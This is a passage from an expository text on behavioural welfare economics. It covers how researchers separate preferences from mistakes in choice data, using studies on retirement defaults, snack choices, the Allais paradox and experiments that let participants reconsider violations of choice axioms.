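Better questions seem to help. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but first interviewed participants about how they had made some of their choices. The interviewer discouraged general explanations and helped participants recall what they had looked at and felt. Participants detected about 80 percent of the swaps after such an interview, compared with about a third without one. So a researcher who wants to know how much Dana desires to learn and to be amused may do better to have her go over particular evenings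 in detail before asking her for reasons or numbers.

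## Separating preferences from mistakes in economics

Economists have mostly tried to improve the evidence from choices instead of replacing it with interviews. Many still rely mainly on choices but discount those that seem to come from error, hoping to find the stable underlying, or latent, preferences.

A woman who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may want safety and be wrong about where to find it, just as Lonnie was wrong about milk. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which workers on average rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Her choice may therefore reflect the same mistake rather than a strong taste for risk.

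### Five warning signs

Beshears and colleagues describe five circumstances in which people's choices are likely to mislead us about what they want. One is passive choice, where people keep whatever option someone else has set as the default. They report that at four companies that changed the default for their retirement plans, 25 to 43 percent of new employees were in the plan six months after being hired when they had to sign up. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 percent were. The employees probably wanted much the same things under both defaults, so at least one set of figures is a poor guide to what they wanted.

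Complexity is another sign that a choice may not reflect what a person prefers. People put off hard decisions, avoid complicated options and misjudge the ones they pick. For every ten extra funds a retirement plan offered, the share of employees who joined was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. When two firms offered a single ready-made combination of contribution rate and investments, enrolment rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, though employees still had all the other options.

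People also choose badly when they have little experience. They learn to return videos on time by paying late fees, but they can't learn how much to save for retirement through repeated attempts, because they retire only once.

Marketing can mislead people. Funds that track the same index of American shares charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten, and differences in service don't explain this. But marketing can also change what people enjoy, so someone who prefers Pepsi in blind tastings may get more pleasure from a bottle with a Coke label.

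The last warning sign is a choice whose costs and benefits come at different times. People often plan one thing and do another, and they may misjudge the future. A household that saves little may care little about later years, or it may underestimate its future medical bills.

None of these signs shows that a particular choice is a mistake. An employee may accept the default because it suits her.

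### Six remedies and what they assume

Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to find what they call normative preferences, meaning those that represent a person's true interests. Each way depends on assumptions.

| Remedy | What the researcher does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Fits a model of both tastes and errors, then decides which parts count as preferences | The model is correct, and so is the decision about what counts |
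| Active decisions | Makes people choose without a default | The default caused the distortion |
| Long-run choice | Gives more weight to experienced people | Experience corrects errors and doesn't change tastes |
| Aggregation | Averages the choices of many people | Errors cancel out |
| Self-reports | Asks people what they want and how confident they are | Reports contain some information about people's goals |
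| Informed choice | Gives more weight to experts and trained people | They have no conflict of interest, and their training isn't just persuasion |

One company tried active decisions by telling new employees to say within 30 days whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. About 95 percent answered. The share who joined was between the shares under opt-in and automatic enrolment, and slightly closer to the latter. This suggests that many people who fail to sign up do want to save.

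The evidence for learning comes from credit cards. New cardholders pay four times as much in fees as people with at least four years' experience, and paying a late fee makes someone a third less likely to pay one the next month. Early fees are therefore better evidence of inexperience than of a willingness to pay $30 to be late with a bill. The same reasoning would be risky for wine or cigarettes, because experience can change how much people want them.

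Averaging across workers would not cancel out their mistakes about the employer's shares, since they tend to misjudge the risk in the same direction. Even a correct average is weak evidence about what one person prefers.

Self-reports often conflict with behaviour. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they saved too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues don't assume such reports are accurate, but argue that a good model should explain both what people do and what they say. Reports can also show which choices to distrust. In one experiment, people who chose funds with high fees were less confident in their choice than those who chose funds with low fees.

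Small amounts of information seem to have little effect on people's choices. A two-page survey explaining how employees could collect free money from their employer's matching contributions did not get them to join the plan.

Structural estimation can end up measuring what is good for people instead of what they desire. In one version, the researcher keeps people's attitudes to risk but discards any impatience that the chance of dying would not justify. Households act as if they discount the future by about 5 percent a year, which is far more than that chance would justify. If they really do want things sooner, discarding this impatience makes the measure less accurate about their desires, even if it measures their interests well.

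### A rule that never overrules choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that one option counts as better than another for a person only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. This rule doesn't require a theory of error. It applies only to choices in the "welfare-relevant domain", meaning those the analyst keeps as evidence after excluding suspect ones.

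The rule can handle some inconsistent choices. Suppose someone choosing between two options at a time picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, so her choices form a circle. Offered all three, she picks A. The rule ranks A above B because she never chooses B when A is available, and it ranks B above C for the same reason. It doesn't rank A against C, because she has chosen each when the other was available, so the ranking contains no circle. The rule can never produce one. If it did, she would never choose any option in the circle when all the others in it were available, but she has to choose something when offered exactly those options.

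Bernheim and Rangel intend the rule as a standard of welfare. They think choices deserve respect because they are choices, whether or not they reveal an underlying aim. We can also use the rule as a cautious way to infer the order of someone's desires, but it is not always cautious enough. If the record covers only evenings when Dana is tired and picks a comedy, the rule wrongly ranks comedies above documentaries. If the record also includes an evening when she is rested and picks a documentary, the rule gives no ranking. It would also give none if she had picked a documentary once in a thousand evenings by pressing the wrong button, unless the analyst knew about the slip and excluded it.

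### Snacks a week ahead and on the spot

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each employee first chose a snack to receive a week later, from healthy options (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again without mentioning the earlier choice.

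In advance, 99 of the 200 chose fruit. On the day, about 70 of those 99 switched to an unhealthy snack, and only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. So about half had planned to have fruit, but only about 17 percent took it. A later Dutch study found a smaller gap in the same direction. According to Medical Xpress' *Making snack food choices* (2008), 27 percent of those who had said they would choose fruit switched a week later, while over 90 percent of those who had planned to have an unhealthy snack kept to their plan.

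Suppose one of the Amsterdam workers chose an apple in advance and a Mars bar on the day. She has chosen each when the other was available, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank them. For the same reason, it doesn't rank fruit against unhealthy snacks for about 75 of the 200 workers. To get a ranking for them, the analyst has to exclude one of the two occasions. About 70 of these workers want fruit more if only the advance choices count, but the unhealthy snack more if only the choices on the day count.

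Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle which occasion to exclude. Someone might trust the advance choice because temptation hadn't yet affected it, while someone else might argue that people overthink a reward at a distance and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Asking the workers in advance which choice should count wouldn't help, because their answer would be another choice made at a distance from the food.

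Bernheim and Rangel do accept one reason for excluding a choice, which is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, see no cars and step in front of traffic coming from the right, but we don't conclude that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel count such a choice as a mistake if it conflicts with what the person chooses when they understand the situation. The Amsterdam workers knew what apples and Mars bars were, so this reason doesn't apply to their choices.

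Read and van Leeuwen use a simple model of impatience to show how one person can make both choices. Suppose fruit brings a benefit of 25 at once and 200 later, chocolate brings 100 at once and 100 later, and any benefit that isn't immediate counts for half.

| | Fruit | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing on the day | 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 | 100 + ½ × 100 = 150 |
| Choosing a week ahead | ½ × (25 + 200) = 112.5 | ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 |

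The model explains the switch, but it doesn't show whether the worker really wants immediate pleasure twice as much as later pleasure or whether something interferes with what she wants. Dana's tiredness raised the same problem.

### Using a theory of the mistake

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, think that analysts can learn from a mistaken choice if they understand the mistake. Suppose a woman has seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row, and accepts a lower payoff to bet on tails. If she values money the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, she must believe that tails is now more likely than heads. This belief is called the gambler's fallacy.

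She can then have blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, or the other way round. She picks blueberries for tails. After six tails in a row, she picks blueberries for heads. Each time, she attaches blueberries to the outcome that she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she must like them more. If blueberries have weight *b*, huckleberries have weight *h*, and she gives tails a 55 percent chance, her first choice implies that

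0.55*b* + 0.45*h* > 0.45*b* + 0.55*h*,

which is true only if *b* is greater than *h*. An analyst who assumed that she understood coins could not have learned this, because with correct beliefs she would have had no reason to favour either arrangement.

The method assumes that she doesn't simply enjoy betting on change, and her choices can't prove this assumption. Köszegi and Rabin reply that every inference from choice needs some such assumption. No choice could refute the idea that a woman would be happiest if someone imposed a painful death on her without giving her any choice. We rule that idea out because it is absurd, just as we ruled out the idea that Dana wants to be ignorant and bored.

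A harder problem arises when two sensible theories explain the same behaviour but imply different things about what the person wants. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. Perhaps she has projection bias, meaning she underestimates how much her wants will change when her condition does. In that case she didn't appreciate how bad the pain would be, and her later choice is the better guide to what she wants. Or perhaps she lacks the self-control to do what she really wants, in which case her plan is the better guide. Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for predictions that would distinguish the two theories.

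The snack experiment provides some evidence of this kind, because Read and van Leeuwen also varied how hungry people were when they chose. Among workers choosing a snack for late afternoon, when they would be hungry, 78 percent of those who were already hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 54 percent of those who had just had lunch. Their current appetite seems to have affected their forecast, as the theory of projection bias predicts.

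But that can't be the whole explanation, because among workers who had just had lunch on both occasions, 74 percent chose fruit in advance and only about 30 percent took it on the day. Read and van Leeuwen think the workers demanded more self-control of themselves next week than they would accept now, like smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. This favours the self-control theory, and so favours treating the advance choice as the better guide to what they wanted. But appetite also influenced the advance choices, so they are not free from error.

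### Whether there is a latent preference to find

The woman with the berries probably had a preference between them before anyone tossed a coin. In other cases it is less clear that there is a stable preference to recover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment from 1990 in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Other students first received the mug, and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups faced the same decision about what to take home, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Already having the mug is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

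Infante and colleagues find the same gap in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risk. Many people would prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000.

If $500,000 has weight 1, $2.5 million has weight *v* and nothing has weight 0, the first preference requires 1 > 0.1*v* + 0.89, so 0.1*v* must be less than 0.11, but the second requires it to be more than 0.11. Anyone who wants to follow expected utility theory has to give up one of these preferences, but the theory doesn't determine which one to give up.

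In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported a related pattern, called preference reversal. They used pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. People often chose the first but put a higher price on the second. For example, a man might choose an 80 percent chance of £5 over a 10 percent chance of £40, but ask £3.50 to sell the first gamble and £5 to sell the second. His choice and his prices imply opposite preferences.

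If the man has a latent preference between the gambles, one of the procedures is biased, perhaps because naming a price makes people think too much about the size of the prize. Slovic later concluded, more radically, that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. In that case the man may have had no preference beforehand.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the people whose ratings companies use to train AI systems. They argue that someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference, while someone with no view may answer just to complete the task. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. If inconsistent answers were just noise around the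 same average, removing them should have made less difference. The result also gives economists a reason to doubt that errors will cancel out.

But people can construct preferences out of stable desires, as when someone who wants both a drink and a flight has to choose between them. Bernheim seems to think people often do this. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) quotes a later paper in which he says that people often bring together the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose. An economist who accepts this can look for desire weights without assuming that everyone already has a ranking of all their options, and the search fails only if the weights themselves change with the question.

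### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues argue that economists who correct people's choices usually assume much more than stable desires. In their view, these economists implicitly imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences and reasons perfectly, but hunger, inattention and the way options are presented stop it from getting what it wants. The economists use psychology to explain the errors, but assume the inner agent's rationality without explaining it.

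Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. Energy companies may sell the same product at different prices, and customers who face complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. We can call this a mistake because everyone agrees that paying less for the same thing is better. We have no similar standard for choosing between an apple and a Mars bar.

The dispute has centred on an imaginary customer named Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and tends to take whichever is displayed more prominently. Hausman supposes that Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, and so truly prefers fruit. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, recounts the reply by Infante and colleagues that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity.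 He thinks about pleasure in front of the cake and about his waistline in front of the mirror, so both views depend on what he happens to be attending to. To show that Joe truly prefers fruit, Hausman would have to show that Joe reasons badly in the cafeteria but not in front of the mirror.

In a 2016 reply, Hausman questioned whether corrected preferences lack a psychological basis and whether there is so little evidence for them. Fumagalli cites this reply to support the view that economists can state the conditions under which a person has an informed preference without imagining an inner agent who holds it. For example, if Joe would choose fruit whenever he had accurate information and thought about both options, we could say he has an informed preference for fruit. Hausman also distinguished this position from that of the behavioural economists under attack. In *‘On the Econ within’*,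 Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting preferences by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. If correcting a person's preferences means finding a set that fits together, we don't have to assume that a perfect reasoner inside them has already produced it.

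In Fumagalli's more detailed version of this defence, an informed preference has to meet conditions of information and consistency, but these don't specify the mental process behind it. Bernheim's later definition of a mistake shows how this can work. A choice is a mistake if it rests on a view of the options that conflicts with the information the person had, and the person would have chosen differently without that error. We can apply this definition to the pedestrian who looks the wrong way, and we don't need to mention any hidden ranking.

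Fumagalli also argues that economists can still learn something about preferences from inconsistent choices. They can often set limits on what someone would pay even if the exact amount depends on how they ask. If a single student valued the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller, we could conclude that the student wanted it more than $3 and less than $8, and leave open how the student ranked it against amounts in between. This range may be the most accurate answer available, but it doesn't help us decide whether to offer the student the mug or $5.

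Fumagalli successfully answers the claim that economists must believe in an inner rational agent. But Fumagalli is defending a theory of welfare, partly by arguing that people with informed and consistent preferences tend to end up better off. That does not show that such preferences match what people already desired. Someone could make Joe consistent by persuading him always to eat fruit or always to eat cake, and at least one of the resulting preferences would misrepresent how much he had wanted each.

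Infante and colleagues' objection also doesn't rule out desire weights. Joe can want health and pleasure, each to some degree, without having a perfect reasoner inside him who has already weighed them up. But when the display draws his attention to the cake, we still have to ask whether it makes him want pleasure more or only gives that desire more effect on his choice.

### Conflicts between levels of preference

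Joe's case may not involve an error. Frankfurt's addict wanted the drug and also wanted that desire not to move him. Joe may likewise want cake and also want to be someone who doesn't give in to cake. Because the second desire is about his own desires rather than about food, he can have both without being mistaken about either. His choice in the cafeteria may then accurately reflect how much the cake attracts him, and his regret in front of the mirror what kind of person he wants to be. An economist who treated the choice of cake as a mistake and gave it less weight would underestimate how much he wanted it.

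DesRoches proposes a version of this view. Joe may have a stable commitment to his health that he feels strongly about and believes he has good reasons for. DesRoches says that Joe expresses a values-based preference when he follows a plan based on this commitment, and that we might describe such preferences as a kind of preference about preferences.

Joe's preparations can be evidence of the commitment. In one of DesRoches's examples, Joe knows that thirst is the main cause of his cravings, so he drinks a litre of water before he enters the cafeteria. The water makes him uncomfortable, so he must care about avoiding the cake at least enough to put up with that. Drinking the water is also a choice, and it is harder to dismiss as mere talk than his resolutions in front of the mirror. But it doesn't show that he wants health more than cake in every situation, since he prepares because he expects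 that he would otherwise choose the cake.

The idea of levels doesn't fit every disputed choice. A household that picks an expensive energy tariff because it misread the prices doesn't want, at any level, to pay more for the same electricity.

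## Testing by letting people reconsider

If someone showed the household a cheaper energy tariff next to its own, the household would probably switch and admit that it had made a mistake. If someone reminded Joe about his health as he reached for the cake, he might take the fruit, or say he had thought about it and still wanted cake. Researchers have turned this kind of conversation into an experiment, which is attractive because the person who made the choice, rather than the researcher, decides whether it was a mistake.

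### The procedure

Researchers record a participant's choices, find out which general principles of choice the participant accepts, and look for conflicts between the two. They then show the participant each conflict and let them change the choice, the principle, both or neither. In some studies, researchers skip the principles and ask participants whether two apparently conflicting choices make sense together.

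One such principle is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If you would pick something from three options, you should also pick it when one of the others is unavailable. Suppose a man prefers a cheap phone to a mid-priced one, but picks the mid-priced one when the shop also stocks a luxury model. When he sees these choices side by side, he may decide that the luxury model was no reason to spend more. Erna, the polite dinner guest who would take the apple only if there were also an orange, violates the principle too. She would probably keep her choices and give up the principle, because it doesn't account for manners.

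| Participant's response | What researchers usually take it to show |
|---|---|
| Changes the choice, keeps the principle | The choice was a mistake |
| Keeps the choice, drops the principle | The choice was intentional, and accepting the principle was the mistake |
| Changes both | Unclear, since the participant now disowns both |
| Changes neither | Unclear, since the participant may be tired, may not see the conflict or may not mind it |

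### The independence axiom

Much of the dispute concerns the independence axiom, on which expected utility theory depends. Under this axiom, if you prefer gamble *p* to gamble *q*, you should also prefer a mixture of *p* and any third gamble *r* to the same mixture of *q* and *r*. In symbols, you should prefer *λp* + (1 − *λ*)*r* to *λq* + (1 − *λ*)*r*, where *λ* is any probability above zero.

*How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2025) gives a well-known example of a violation. People choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but choose a 20 percent chance of $4,000 over a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75 percent chance of nothing. This divides both chances of winning by four, and the effect is named after this common ratio.

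If $3,000 has weight 1, $4,000 has weight *v* and nothing has weight 0, the first choice requires 1 > 0.8*v*, so *v* must be less than 1.25. The second requires 0.2*v* > 0.25, so *v* must be more than 1.25. No value of *v* fits both choices.

To see the appeal of the axiom, imagine drawing a card from a shuffled pack. If it is not a spade, you get nothing. If it is, you choose between $3,000 and the 80 percent chance of $4,000. You know you would take the $3,000, so it would be odd to plan, before drawing, to gamble. But before the draw, planning to take the money gives you a 25 percent chance of $3,000, and planning to gamble gives you a 20 percent chance of $4,000.

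On the other hand, someone who gambles and loses in the first pair knows they gave up a certain $3,000 and may regret it badly, whereas someone who loses in the second pair can tell themselves they would probably have lost anyway. If a person wants to avoid that regret, the weights 0, 1 and *v* leave out something they desire, and "correcting" their choices would hide it. Similarly, Dana's tiredness might interfere with her desires, or she might also want to avoid effort.

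Some economists have suggested that random errors could produce the common-ratio pattern even if nobody's preferences fit it. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues used a method that separates noise from preference under weaker assumptions, and found a systematic preference that noise can't explain. But a systematic preference can still be a mistake by the person's own standards, so it is worth asking people to reconsider their choices.

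We can also learn about someone's desires from how they resolve the conflict. If they switch to the 25 percent chance of $3,000, *v* is less than 1.25, and if they switch to the 80 percent chance of $4,000, *v* is more than 1.25.

### Arguing with participants

The statistician Leonard Savage was an early subject of this test. In 1952 Maurice Allais showed him a pair of problems like the one in the previous section, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. He had violated what he called the sure-thing principle, a form of independence. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect which of them you choose.

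In 1974 Slovic and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 participants a version of Allais's problems with imaginary money. Participants whose choices violated the principle then read an argument for following it, and those whose choices followed it read an argument for violating it in the way Allais had defended. When participants chose again, violations were still the most common pattern.

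Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the test with larger samples and real money. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes their results as confirming the earlier finding. In the first of these studies, 60 of 147 participants violated the principle before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards. Although the total barely changed, 32 people started to follow the principle and 33 stopped.

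The violations also shifted towards one pattern. At first they were split fairly evenly between the pattern Allais had defended and its reverse, for which nobody has offered a good argument. Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. Participants seem to have given up violations they couldn't justify, while many adopted a violation after reading a justification for it.

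If people who change their choice after reading an argument were wrong the first time, then some erred by violating the principle and others by following it. That is possible, because different people may want different things. But perhaps many participants had no settled preference and were persuaded by whichever argument they read. An experiment that offered only Savage's argument would not have revealed this, and would have made the principle look more popular than it was.

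### Showing people their own choices

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) avoided arguing with participants. They asked 596 Cornell University students to imagine investing for retirement. Each investment gave chances of different amounts to spend every year from age 65. The students saw the same investments in several forms, for example as one gamble followed by another or as a single gamble with the same overall chances. A half chance of a half chance is a quarter chance, so the form should make no difference to someone who cares only about the amounts and their probabilities.

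When a student chose differently in two forms, the program displayed both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify this. Students who said no could change one choice, both or neither. About half the time, the program asked the same question about choices that already agreed. These placebo questions showed how often students would change an answer just because they were asked about it.

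Of the 275 students whom the researchers invited back two to four weeks later, 237 returned and repeated the experiment. In 46.0 percent of cases where their choices conflicted, these students revised them to agree, but they changed choices that already agreed in only 1.9 percent of cases. Their choices conflicted in 22.4 percent of possible cases at the start and 8.4 percent by the end of the second session. Circular preferences fell even more, from 38.1 to 5.3 percent of possible cases.

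One kind of conflict did not become rarer. Some students made a different investment choice at age 50 depending on whether they had already turned down a safe investment at 35. Choices conflicted in this way in 13.9 percent of cases at first and 14.2 percent at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that these students were comparing later payoffs with the safe one they had rejected. The model they tested predicted that this would make people bolder, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. Whatever the explanation, the result shows that students did not simply remove every inconsistency the researchers pointed out.

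Students in the later part of the study explained their revisions by saying that they had made a mistake in 45.7 percent of cases, and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted in 38.4 percent. Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as support for the principles, because they think the second means that deliberation helped students to understand their preferences. But if the second answer is literally true, the first choice may have been accurate about what the student wanted at the time.

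### Choosing principles in advance

Unlike the Cornell students, participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) could choose a principle to follow. The study asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they wanted a rule to choose for them or would rather choose for themselves. Coloured circles stood for gambles the participants had not yet seen. If someone picked the transitivity rule and then chose A over B and B over C, the computer could pick A over C for them, and they would receive whatever A paid.

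The rules included six standard axioms:

- **Transitivity:** if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the principle that the phone buyer violated.
- **Independence:** the principle in the common-ratio example.
- **Branch independence:** if two gambles share a possible result, replacing it with another shared result should not change your choice.
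- **Stochastic dominance:** choose a gamble that gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- **Consistency:** if you choose A over B once, always do so.

Each axiom also had an opposite, which Nielsen and Rehbeck call a control axiom. The control for transitivity, for example, is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should choose C over A. Few people would want to follow such a rule, so anyone who picks it is probably confused, eager to please or keen to avoid making decisions.

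On average, participants picked standard axioms about 85 percent of the time and control axioms about 10 percent of the time. Those who had picked an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They violated it in 30 percent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't picked it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then showed participants their conflicts, telling them only that the rule would have led to a different choice. Participants could change anything or nothing.

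| Response | Conflicts with standard axioms (468) | Conflicts with control axioms (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed gambles to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

Among people who resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices by changing only one of them, 79 percent kept the axiom and changed their choices when the axiom was a standard one, compared with 36 percent when it was a control. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes, but warn against assuming that all are.

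Conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. In a version of the experiment where participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last. This suggests that many participants were tired and had not decided to live with the conflict.

The averages also combine very different rates. Participants changed their gambles in 78 percent of conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but in only 34 percent of conflicts with independence. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their gambles in 31 percent of conflicts with independence and 31 percent of conflicts with its opposite. So the experiment gives no reason to think that people regard violations of independence in particular as mistakes.

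### Which axioms, and which gambles

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. The original analysis counted every conflict as a separate observation, so people with many conflicts, and axioms with many test questions, had more influence on the result. After correcting for this, Bayle and colleagues found that people revised their choices towards the standard axiom more than towards its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

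They then ran a new online experiment on the independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Participants who had picked the axiom and violated it changed their gambles to fit it in 21 percent of cases on average, compared with 7 percent for the control axiom. This confirms the effect, but the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory. 51 percent of the online participants picked the control axiom, compared with 12 percent of the original participants, so many people in the online experiment may not have understood the rules or paid attention.

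The test found no clear effect for the other four axioms, but there may still be one. Only 5 percent of the original participants picked the opposite of consistency, for example, which leaves very few cases to compare. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject independence, or may fail to see how it applies to complicated gambles. If people understand the axiom and reject it, their choices may accurately reflect what they desire, but if they can't see that their choices conflict with it, those choices may be mistakes that this test can't detect.

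Herweg and colleagues question the original design itself. They worry that standard axioms look unusually attractive next to absurd ones, and that the experiment didn't make clear why anyone might want to violate them. It also gave no chance to revise to people who had rejected an axiom from the start. So Herweg and colleagues dropped the control axioms, called the others "choice assistants", and let everyone revisit all the relevant choices. They also used gambles that offered a reason to violate an axiom, as in this example:

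| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 percent chance of €30. The first has a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent (18 + 20), so the first stochastically dominates the second. But someone who takes the first has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and knowing that the second would have paid €30. In an earlier study, where the payoffs were in pounds and the amounts were a third as large, 42 percent of 90 participants chose the second gamble.

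Herweg and colleagues tested the axioms of stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant changed their choices to fit the axiom and finally endorsed it, and as intentional if the participant kept violating the axiom and finally rejected it. Of the violations that fitted either description, nearly 70 percent were intentional. They could classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24 percent never violated an axiom, 24 percent did so only by mistake, and 52 percent intentionally violated at least one.

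Their results seem to contradict the earlier ones even for transitivity, where most violations now looked intentional. The gambles may explain much of the difference. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three transitivity tests in the original experiment, one option was clearly better, so anyone who violated transitivity probably wasn't paying attention. The gambles in the later experiment gave people a reason to violate it. Whether a violation is a mistake therefore seems to depend on the particular choice as well as the axiom. We can't infer from either experiment what share of ordinary people's inconsistent choices are mistakes, because the researchers selected gambles that would produce violations.

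### What a revision shows

Suppose a participant sees that two of her choices conflict and changes one. She may be correcting a choice that misrepresented what she wanted. She may only want to look consistent, to the researcher or to herself. Or thinking about the choices may have given her a new preference. Only correcting an error makes the revised choice a more accurate measure of what she wanted when the experiment began.

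Researchers have used several safeguards to tell these explanations apart.

| Study | Control axioms | Also showed choices without a conflict | Retest weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck | Yes | No | No |
| Herweg and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Bayle and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Control axioms test whether people will follow any rule that a researcher points to. In the laboratory, participants changed their gambles to fit standard axioms in 47 percent of conflicts and control axioms in 20 percent, so some of the changes to fit standard axioms may also be mere compliance. But control axioms can't distinguish someone who has noticed a real mistake from someone who wants to look sensible, because both will follow transitivity and reject its opposite.

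All four studies also used fairly neutral wording and let people keep their conflicting choices. This reduces the pressure to change in a particular direction, though showing someone a conflict may still suggest that something is wrong. Asking people about choices that already agree is a partial check on this. The students' 1.9 percent shows that a question alone rarely made them change an answer, but not how they reacted to being shown that their choices conflicted.

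Some evidence suggests that compliance matters. In the online follow-up by Nielsen and Rehbeck, participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their gambles to fit independence in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If people revised towards the axiom mainly because they saw their mistake, we might expect careful reasoners to do it more. But people who find gambles difficult may make more mistakes and welcome a rule that helps. One participant wrote that the choices that conflicted with the rule had been the hardest.

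A delayed retest can show whether revisions are arbitrary. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two conflicting choices to change will end each session with consistent choices, but not necessarily the same ones. Benjamin and colleagues found that 68.1 percent of first choices matched across the two sessions, compared with 72.2 percent of final choices. Among the minority of students who faced the same amounts of money both times, the figures were 72.5 and 77.7 percent. These increases are small, but they suggest that reconsidering brought students closer to something fairly stable.

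The retest also showed that some of the effect wore off. Students began the second session with more conflicts than they had at the end of the first, though fewer than at the start of the first. Benjamin and colleagues think the students had probably learned to try harder to avoid inconsistencies. If so, part of the lasting improvement came from trying to be consistent, which might or might not bring their choices closer to their desires.

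Even a perfect retest could not distinguish a corrected error from a lasting new preference, because both would produce the same choices weeks later. Evidence from before the experiment would help. If a student had already turned down risky investments with her own savings, and then changed a hypothetical choice from risky to cautious, she was probably correcting her answer to match a desire she already had.

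Another approach is to vary what people think about when they reconsider. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) models a person who is prompted to think about one kind of consequence but given no new information. For example, a household may replace a working car with a more comfortable one, or keep the old car and give more to charity. In the model, a prompt that emphasises the moral consequences can switch the household only towards the donation, and stronger prompts of the same kind never bring it back to the new car. But Ertemel does not assume that the switch corrects an error. A researcher could also try a prompt about comfort. If that moved similar households back towards the new car, the prompts would be changing their choices without showing which choice matched their desires better.

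Reconsideration also can't reveal a mistake that never produces a conflict. If the record covers only Dana's tired evenings, the researcher has no conflicting choice to show her. If it also includes a Saturday when she was rested and chose a documentary, the researcher can ask her whether the difference makes sense. She may say it does, because she was tired on the other evenings, but her answer doesn't settle whether those evenings' choices were mistakes.

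## Testing for misunderstanding, doubt and known errors

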